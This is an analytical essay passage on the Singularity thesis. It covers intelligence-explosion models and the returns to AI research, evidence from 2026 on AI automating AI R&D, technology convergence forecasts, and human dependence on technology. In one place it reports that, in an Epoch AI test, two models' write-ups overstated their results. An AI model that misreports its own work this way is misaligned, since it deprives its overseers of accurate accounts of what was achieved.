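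Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The long-run gain depends heavily on whether this is true. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total never exceeds about 21%.

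Chalmers also shows that the argument requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as science or warfare. It doesn't have to assume that intelligence is a single thing. This makes the argument easier to test, but it also adds a way for it to fail, because AI could become extraordinarily good at writing AI software without becoming much better at anything else.

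### Is improving AI a separate skill?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth. One of the strongest, in his view, is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. A speech recognizer that learns from more data becomes better at recognizing speech, but its learning algorithm stays the same. People, too, learn new tasks far more easily than they learn to learn better.

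In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) answered that a machine better than people in every field would also be better at AI research. That follows from the definition, but it doesn't show that such a machine is possible, and Yampolskiy conceded that this objection was probably Walsh's strongest. There is now a better answer. The systems Walsh described each did one job, whereas today's language models write and test the code that trains other models. People also ask them to improve learning algorithms, so researchers can measure how well they do it.

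Walsh also argues that speed isn't the same as intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. A more relevant reply is that speed multiplies whatever ability a system already has. A dog has no chess ability to multiply, but a model that can do competent research would gain a great deal from running faster or in more copies.

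An AI company could run a very large number of copies of an expert-level AI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also doesn't show that millions of AI researchers could divide up the work usefully.

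Walsh also objects that human intelligence is just one point on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, so nothing special need happen when machines pass it. Yampolskiy replies with the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is also a universal computer, so the thesis can't make the human level special. Chalmers has a better answer. He puts the threshold at the ability to produce a better designer, wherever that lies. A system well below the human level in other respects could in principle cross it.

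In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single example from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern will last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could answer the second point by treating design ability, rather than intelligence, as the quantity that increases itself. But Turing's machines had no obvious design ability, so the example would then provide no evidence of feedback.

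### Limits and scales of measurement

Walsh and Thorstad point out that physics limits any machine. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But physical limits would prevent runaway progress only if they are not far above human intelligence, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agrees that people need not be near the limit, but sees little reason to assume it is far above them.

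Walsh's argument from computational complexity is narrower. Faster computers cannot solve undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve, and they help little with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with their size. Yampolskiy replies that a machine could be superintelligent without solving either kind.

Whether growth in intelligence looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes linear if one measures the logarithm of intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

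The chess data settle little because chess ratings are already logarithms, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A gain of 400 points anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither description is more correct than the other. Many economists therefore model an AI system's efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, rather than try to measure its intelligence.

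### How diminishing returns and a growing workforce compete

Walsh and Thorstad both raise the objection of diminishing returns. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, so the system never exceeds double its original intelligence. Thorstad cites drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Yampolskiy replies that some shrinking series still add up to infinity, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is true, but this series grows too slowly to represent runaway progress, since it needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

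A stronger reply is that research effort grows too. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research effort that has gone into it so far, both starting at 1. The returns model has two equations:

- A = R^r, where r measures the returns to research effort.
- dR/dt = kA, because AI does all the research and better software supplies proportionally more of it.

To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

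| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 174 months | About 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 1.5 months | About 4.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply software quality by 1,024. At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. In the growth equation Sandberg discusses, the exponent φ equals 2 − 1/r, so growth is hyperbolic whenever r is above 1.

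Discoveries get harder in all three rows. Even at r = 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more effort than the last. Thorstad is right that this growing difficulty compounds over many cycles, but so does the workforce, and r determines which grows faster. His drug figures don't show what r is for AI software, and they come from a field where better drugs don't add researchers.

### What is the value of r?

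In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), the economist Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range is entirely above 1, the level below which progress would fizzle out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

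Chan and colleagues used the averages from Ho and Whitfill to calculate how fast an explosion might go. Their model adds a parameter, λ, for how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. With λ at 1.40 and r at about 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software is making AI training more efficient. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

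The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect the pace to less than double because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The dramatic result therefore comes from the assumptions that r is above 1, that AI does all the research and that nothing else is scarce, rather than from the high λ.

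The historical estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some gains attributed to research may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting published authors, a crude measure when companies keep much of their work secret. They argue that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realize and that experiments are the best way to improve them. On present evidence, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but it remains quite possible that r is low enough for progress to fade.

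### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments on. Economists often model this with a formula in which two inputs partly substitute for each other. Let C be computing power and L research labour, both equal to 1 today. Research output is then

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling, however much labour AI supplies. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* At ρ = −1 it is only 2. A ceiling of 30 would still allow a year of software progress every 12 days, while a ceiling of 2 would hardly count as an explosion. Epoch AI, in a post that Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of how far labour can replace experiments in AI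 research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to fit two versions of a formula for how readily labour can replace computing power. In the first, labour replaces computing power easily enough that a software explosion is possible. The second assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and it finds the two inputs such poor substitutes that a software explosion is impossible. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which version is right.

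The next question is whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. But greater efficiency also lets companies train larger models, and experiments may have to grow with them to stay useful. Researchers already predict some results from very small runs. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones, so someone who had tested it only on a small scale might have underrated it.

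Tasks that AI can't do create a similar problem. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. This is a sound objection to unlimited growth, but a tenfold acceleration is what Chan and colleagues worry about. They cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could overcome such bottlenecks. No one has good data on which tasks will resist automation, or for how long.

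Large training runs can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers there are. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one pass through the feedback loop takes, and proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it stays fixed, even larger gains per loop can't make capability infinite by a finite date.

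A fixed delay in each loop prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be explosive. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each loop adds the square of its current value. In a continuous version of this model, capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. With separate loops of three months each, it rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year.

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, progress would first speed up as AI took over from people, then settle into very fast exponential growth as generation times reached their minimum, and finally level off.

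Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nothing in the evidence comes close to supporting such growth. A few years of much faster progress is a smaller claim that needs less evidence. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme versions are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement with consequences for safety is credible.

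### What AI could do as a researcher in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a large share of the work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

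The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by mid-2028.

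The doubling time used to be about seven months, so this is acceleration in the strong sense. But time horizons can exaggerate progress. A model with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work will finish half of all 69-hour tasks. Cutting that chance to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138 hours, and eliminating mistakes makes it infinite. As Ord says, a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

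*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, in which Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention.

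This is only one problem, and neither of the two original models was the best available by the end of the year. Still, the gap between METR's and Epoch AI's results matters for the feedback argument. A model that quickly carries out other people's ideas removes one source of delay, but progress then depends on how fast people have good ideas. AI would have to supply the ideas too in order to sustain the loop by itself.

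AI that improves AI has begun to cause runaway progress in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or roughly a century of machine time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from. A month later the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can approximately solve. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduced a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

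These proofs show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. But mathematics has an unusual advantage, because an AI system can use a proof-checking program to find out whether its argument is correct. AI research shares some of this advantage, since experiments can measure whether a change improves a model's score. The results are noisier, slower and more expensive to get, however, and they can mislead, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can invent, but weaker evidence that it can speed up its own development.

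### Has the feedback started to speed up progress?

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

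A month later, in an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements can be true. If discoveries are getting harder, steady progress takes more and more effort, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. AI might then have kept progress from slowing without accelerating it. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it rests on an index that the company tracked over time.

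In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This strengthens the case for a software explosion, because software is the part of progress that AI can contribute to most directly. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers may need many chips to discover an algorithm that later saves chips, in which case experiments would replace training as the bottleneck.

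AI is therefore already helping to improve AI, but no public evidence shows that this feedback has become self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, though newer systems are probably approaching it. A company's share of AI-written code can't show whether that level has been reached, because AI could write nearly all the code while people still spent their time choosing problems and waiting for training runs to finish. A better test would compare similar research teams with and without AI, or track how much progress a company makes for each unit of human work and computing power.

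Estimating r properly would require knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would also want to know the generation time of each company's main feedback loops. The companies hold most of these figures, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

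## Do the new technologies converge?

Premise 3 of the Singularity thesis is that separate technologies reinforce one another, which futurists usually call convergence. They use the word in three senses:

- Combination: one product uses several technologies, as a smartphone uses a radio, a camera and a computer.
- Mutual acceleration: progress in one technology speeds up the development of another, as cheaper computing helped to make reading a genome cheap.
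- Joint arrival: several technologies mature at about the same time and together bring about one transforming event.

Engineers often combine technologies, but this is little evidence about the future, since they can combine ones that stopped improving long ago. Even an impressive combination may not speed up progress in the fields it draws on. Moderna's covid-19 vaccine wraps a genetic message in a fatty particle about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. The company's scientists designed the message in two days in January 2020, working from a digital copy of the virus's genome. The vaccine combines genetics, nanotechnology and computing, yet US regulators authorized it only eleven months later because people still had to test and make it.

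The Singularity thesis requires several fields to mature together, so the slowest one determines the date. Suppose each of four fields has an even chance of maturing by 2045. If they advance independently, the chance that all four mature by then is one in sixteen, or about 6%. If a single cause drives all four, the chance could be as high as 50%. The case for joint arrival therefore depends on the fields accelerating one another enough for the slow ones to keep up with the fast ones.

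### Garreau's GRIN technologies

In the *Prologue* to *Radical Evolution* (2005), Garreau describes the four GRIN technologies (genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology) as "intermingling and feeding on one another". He is claiming that advances in each field speed up the others, but his examples don't show this. University of Pennsylvania scientists had used only genetics to breed hugely muscular mice. Engineers at Berkeley had combined robotics with computing to build a powered suit that made a 180-pound load feel like 4.4 pounds, but this doesn't show that either field made the other advance faster.

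Garreau also sets out three hypotheses: that people are riding a curve of exponential change, that the change is unprecedented in human history, and that it is transforming human nature. He writes that the people in his book "are testing" them. Jensen, who relies on Garreau for this part of his argument, treats these open questions as causes, describing them as "working together to create the environment for Singularity to emerge". Garreau invites the misreading by also stating as fact that the four fields are creating a curve of change unlike any before.

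In Garreau's Heaven scenario, something far grander replaces humanity within two generations. In Hell, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years, or by around 2030. Prevail, the scenario he favours, has no date and is full of "hiccups and reverses and loops". Heaven and Hell both depend on the technologies advancing smoothly together, whereas Prevail would suit a world in which some fields advance quickly and others stall.

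The *Prologue* also contains a shorter scenario, set 15 years after Garreau wrote it. A law student comes home for the holidays and describes classmates who read books in minutes, go a week without sleep and send one another silent messages. Garreau presents this as what could happen if some of the engineering then under way worked, not as a prediction. The 15 years ended in about 2020, and no student can buy any of these abilities, so much of that engineering has failed or is late.

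*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report from a US government initiative, had already made a similar case. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation edited the report, which grew out of a workshop in December 2001. Its four fields were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, whereas Garreau's list has robotics in place of cognitive science. Several of the benefits that Jensen lists under Heaven, including links between brains and machines that would "ensure military superiority", closely follow the report's wording.

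Roco and Bainbridge argued that technologies should converge because all matter, living or not, has the same building blocks at the scale of a nanometre (a billionth of a metre). Tools that work at that scale should therefore serve every field. This is a sensible argument for funding shared research, but in practice working at the same scale has not produced many shared tools. A chip factory and a plant that makes vaccine particles, for example, both work at the nanoscale but have almost no equipment in common.

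### The Army War College study of 2020

In *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035*, five students at the US Army War College tried to predict how, when and where eight fields were likely to converge in ways relevant to the US Army over the next 15 years (Delcour, Duncan and colleagues, 2020). The fields were AI, biotechnology, quantum technology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, autonomous technology, robotics and information technology. The students were four military officers and a State Department official. None of them specialized in these fields, and they had 24 weeks to complete the study.

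Team members wrote short reports on single innovations. Most reports included a date and a phrase from a standard list, such as "likely" or "highly likely". The team settled on 31 innovations and looked for groups of them that would matter to the Army by 2035, using time series analysis, network analysis, structured group discussion and, by their own account, intuition.

Intuition must have done much of the work. Delcour and colleagues wrote that 31 innovations could converge in about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ ways. That figure is 31³¹, which counts ordered lists in which the same innovation can appear many times. The number of different groups of two or more innovations is about 2.1 billion, which is far smaller but still more than any team could examine. They judged at least six convergences likely or highly likely:

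- AI that manages a decentralized network secured by a quantum internet, by 2035
- mass-produced interfaces, first worn and later implanted, that reduce or end the use of touchscreens, by 2035
- large cities that use AI to run their services together, by 2025, with 6G mobile networks joining by 2035
- colonies of robots at sea, underground, in deserts and in space, by 2035
- small, stealthy robots that escape detection, by 2030
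- autonomous machines that find minerals and make weapon parts from them in the field, by 2030

All six are combinations. The network analysis came closer to measuring mutual acceleration, because it estimated how much each field would gain from innovations in the others. Robotics, AI and autonomous systems gained the most. Nanotechnology and neurotechnology gained little, although they helped the other fields a great deal. If that is right, the benefits flow mostly one way, which fits poorly with Garreau's picture of four fields advancing one another. But the links in the network record the team's own judgements, so the result is a summary of opinion.

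Some of the dates also conflict, with products expected about five years before technologies they depend on. According to the key findings, large cities will integrate their operations with decentralized AI by 2025, but a later chapter gives 2030 as the earliest date for that kind of AI. The machines that make weapon parts in the field by 2030 rely on 6G, which the team elsewhere expects by 2035. Delcour and colleagues nevertheless rated their confidence in the convergences as high. The analyst who forecast robot colonies also reported high confidence, after working alone and without a structured method.

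### How the dates have turned out so far

Enough of the deadlines have passed, or the events come early, to check several of the individual forecasts.

| Forecast in 2020 | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature quantum repeater, a device that extends quantum networks | Highly likely by 2022 | Did not arrive on time |
| Fully autonomous air transport in big cities | Likely by 2025 | Partly: China licensed two operators of pilotless passenger aircraft in 2025 |
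| US approval of smart contact lenses | Highly likely by 2025 | Not for lenses with displays |
| Gene drives released against pests | Likely by 2025 | None released |
| 100-qubit quantum computer from Alibaba's laboratory | Likely by 2030 | Alibaba closed the laboratory in 2023; IBM had passed 100 qubits in 2021 |
| Autonomous AI on sale | Highly likely by 2027 | Yes, early |

The successes are mostly in computing. IBM passed 100 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) nine years before the date set for Alibaba, and companies were selling AI agents that work for hours on their own well before 2027. The misses are mostly in fields that require building a physical product and persuading a regulator that it is safe. A gene drive, for example, makes nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit a chosen gene, so the gene can spread through a whole wild population. Governments have good reason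 to hesitate before allowing a gene drive because they may be unable to recall it.

A correct forecast about a technology can still be wrong about who will supply it. The team based much of its air taxi forecast on the German company Lilium, which became insolvent in 2024. It also discussed the Chinese company EHang and warned that it could go bankrupt, but EHang made the aircraft that China licensed.

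The forecast for contact lenses relied heavily on one company, Mojo Vision, which had raised more than $100 million. Its lens still needed clinical trials, and the report put medical approval at three to seven years. Mojo Vision stopped work on the lens in 2023. In 2022, regulators approved a lens that releases an allergy drug. The report's definition of "smart" is broad enough that it might cover this lens, so the forecast is too loosely defined to score.

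Other forecasts are poorly supported by the team's own evidence. Delcour and colleagues expected "smart dust", tiny wireless sensors scattered like grains of sand, to reach mainstream use by 2028. They cited a 2018 estimate by the research firm Gartner that widespread use was more than ten years away, which would put it after 2028. They also thought graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, was highly likely to replace lithium-ion batteries by 2030, although their own figures showed that graphene devices stored 28 watt-hours per kilogram and lithium-ion batteries stored 200. They assumed that lithium-ion batteries couldn't get much cheaper, but prices have fallen since, and electric cars still run on them.

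The forecast about small robots deserves more credit. The team expected armies to shift from a few expensive platforms towards many cheap, "good enough" ones, and both sides in Ukraine now use cheap drones in enormous numbers. The team thought soft materials, robots modelled on animals, and swarms would drive this shift, but most of those drones have ordinary motors and cameras and a human pilot. The shift came years earlier than the team expected, without most of the convergence that was supposed to cause it.

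A different War College team took up the subject a year later in *The Convergence of "Exciting" Technologies Between 2030 and 2040* (Casiano, Dempsey and colleagues, 2021). They defined convergence as seemingly unrelated technologies connecting to form an unexpected military capability, which again means combination. They looked for lesser-known technologies, so their list of 17 has little in common with the earlier one. It includes unsinkable metal, wood that conducts electricity and "digital telepathy" in everyday life by 2030. They thought it highly likely that laboratories would develop "elementary wireless capabilities to control human thoughts" within three to five years. The five years ended in spring 2026, and nobody has demonstrated this capability in people.

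### Four fields at four speeds

The GRIN technologies are at very different stages. Information technology is furthest ahead, mainly because of AI. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Genetics has also produced treatments, but more slowly. In 2012 researchers turned the bacterial system CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, and in late 2023 British and US regulators approved the first medicine based on it, for sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an edit designed for him alone, about six months after they began work on it. That was remarkably fast, but it was for one patient with a deadly disease, for whom a long trial was impossible. Jensen expected people to modify and enhance their DNA, but both of these treatments are for disease, and nobody sells an edit that makes a healthy person stronger or cleverer.

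AI and biology meet most directly in drug discovery. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Phase 3 is the last stage before a company seeks approval. The company calls it the world's first Phase 3 trial of an innovative drug driven by generative AI. AI identified the protein that the drug blocks and helped design the molecule. According to Insilico Medicine's July announcement (2026), patients who took 60 mg once a day in an earlier trial could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air, on average, after 12 weeks.

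Twelve weeks is a short time in a long illness, and *AI Meets IPF*, a post on a Springer Nature site, acknowledges that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. The post also argues that AI gives new drugs a much better chance of approval. The Phase 3 trial is a fair test of that claim, though the result for one drug can't settle it.

Robotics has recently begun to benefit greatly from AI. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its model *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding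 in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

The second result is better evidence of mutual acceleration, because progress in text models carried over to robots. Neither result shows a robot that is ready for work. A robot with a 96% success rate fails once in 25 attempts, which could mean several stoppages an hour on a busy production line. A simulation also leaves out worn joints, slippery parts and the cost of breaking something.

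Nanotechnology is furthest behind the thesis's predictions. Jensen wrote that it "promises to deliver autonomous machines, self-replicating devices and new materials" that would exist inside other technologies or even living bodies. The new materials now exist, as do vaccine particles and chips with features a few nanometres across, but the self-replicating machines do not. Garreau wrote that a $3.7 billion research bill President George W. Bush signed in 2003 could lead to medical robots that hunt cancer cells in the bloodstream, but more than twenty years later doctors still cannot prescribe them.

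The nearest thing to a self-replicating machine is made of living cells. In 2021 American researchers reported that clumps of frog cells, in shapes a computer had selected, could gather loose cells into new clumps able to do the same. The clumps could copy themselves only in a dish that the researchers had stocked with loose frog cells. Building a machine that copies itself from raw atoms or molecules, the original meaning of molecular nanotechnology, is much harder, and no laboratory has come close.

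### Can AI speed up the slow fields?

Jensen's version of the argument requires all four GRIN technologies, so a delay in biology or nanotechnology delays the outcome it predicts. One slow field would not matter much if the others could advance without it. An AI system, for example, could transform the economy without nanorobots or gene editing.

A more optimistic reply is that AI will speed up all four. In support, the 2020 study reports that researchers in Vancouver used AI to cut the time needed to discover, test and produce a material from nine months to five days, making the process more than fifty times as fast. As a caution, it also cites Panasonic, which reported a 25% gain in speed when it used AI to search for materials. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, but companies often see a similar gap between the speed of one laboratory process and the speed of the whole business.

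Insilico Medicine expects its drug rentosertib to win approval in September 2030, four years after the first dose of its Phase III trial in September 2026. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) describes the trial, which will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, as "surprisingly traditional". The company expects to spend 26 months recruiting patients, until November 2028. It then expects to take 13 months to follow the last of them and report initial results, in December 2029, and 9 months for the application and its review.

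AI could help with much of this. If it halved the time for recruitment and for the application and review, the whole process would take about two and a half years instead of four. Even if it cut both to nothing, 13 months would remain, because doctors must observe patients for a year to see what a drug does to their lungs over that time. A faster route would need a different kind of evidence, such as an early blood test that reliably predicts the outcome, and researchers would need long trials to validate it.

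AI might greatly increase medical progress by 2035 even if every trial takes as long as it does now. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. Companies could also run more trials at once.

Long trials limit how many times researchers can learn from a result and try again. Two four-year trials fit back to back between the end of 2026 and the start of 2035, while an AI company that trains a new model every three months could complete 32 rounds. If each round brought the same improvement in both fields, they would be much further apart at the end of the period than at the start. With trials this long, a new implant or gene therapy has to enter late-stage testing by about 2031 to be in wide use by 2035.

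Building factories causes similar delays, but these are easier to overcome. Robots could work around the clock, build more factories and make more robots, without having to wait for changes in patients' lungs. Each new factory would still require digging foundations, installing machinery and connecting to the power grid. If robots become reliable enough to do most of that work, manufacturing could accelerate far more than medicine. The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that this is plausible, though it involved packing parts, which is much simpler than building a production line.

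There is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the other fields, but much weaker evidence that they speed up AI or one another. Better robots and gene editing have so far done little to speed up AI, although advances in chipmaking certainly have. If all four fields sped one another up, premise 3 would give us reason to expect a Singularity even if AI never learned to improve itself. But if AI is the common cause of progress in the others, the premise adds little support of its own, and whether the technologies arrive together by 2045 depends on how far AI advances and how quickly people can test and build what it designs.

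## Human dependence on technology and merger with it

Premise 4 of the Singularity thesis is that people will depend more and more on technology until they merge with it. Critics have examined this premise less than the others, perhaps because the growing dependence seems obvious. But most of the evidence that people offer for an eventual merger supports only the claim that dependence is growing.

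### Use, reliance, dependence and merger

People use a technology when they choose it for a task. They rely on it when losing it would disrupt their plans. They depend on it when they no longer have the alternatives or skills to do without it, so losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never had it. They merge with it when it becomes a physical or functional part of them.

Spectacles are usually a case of reliance. A very short-sighted person who breaks a pair can't drive home, but sees no worse than if they had never owned any. The case is harder to classify if that person drives a lorry for a living. Adopting a technology can lead people to give up other ways of life as well as other tools, and if they then lose it, they lose more than the tool itself.

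Satellite navigation can make people dependent on it by weakening their own skills. A driver who hasn't read a map for fifteen years may get lost more easily than one who never stopped using them. Even people who have never asked a phone for directions depend on navigation satellites, because mobile networks and power companies set their clocks by the satellites' signals, which Jensen calls "the mechanical heartbeat of the global cyber system".

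The power grid is the clearest case of dependence, and it shows that people can depend on a technology without merging with it. A city in 1850 had wells, oil lamps, coal stoves and horses. If a modern city lost its electricity for a month, its water pumps would stop and it would have few of these alternatives, so its people would be worse off than those of 1850.

A pacemaker, by contrast, is inside the body, but the patient may not depend on it in this sense. If it fails, many patients return to the condition they were in before the operation. Others do depend on it, because doctors treat some rhythm disorders by destroying the heart's own electrical connection and letting the pacemaker take over. Dependence on brain implants varies too. A paralysed person who loses one can go back to an older aid if it still works and someone remembers how to set it up.

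The definition of merger is unclear mainly because of the word "functional". The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, which Jensen cites, that people have always made tools part of their thinking. If consulting a phone all day counts as merger, premise 4 is already true and doesn't point to any coming transformation. Kurzweil's forecast requires merger through implants that healthy people choose to have, which has hardly begun.

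### Jensen's argument from adoption

Jensen argues from history that people readily adopt new technology and adapt it to new purposes. His main example is ARPANET, the network that American researchers launched in 1969 to share data and computers. It grew into the internet, which people used for shopping, education and social life. His other example is the mobile phone, which spread even faster. India, Nigeria and Afghanistan never had widespread landlines and went straight to nearly nationwide mobile service.

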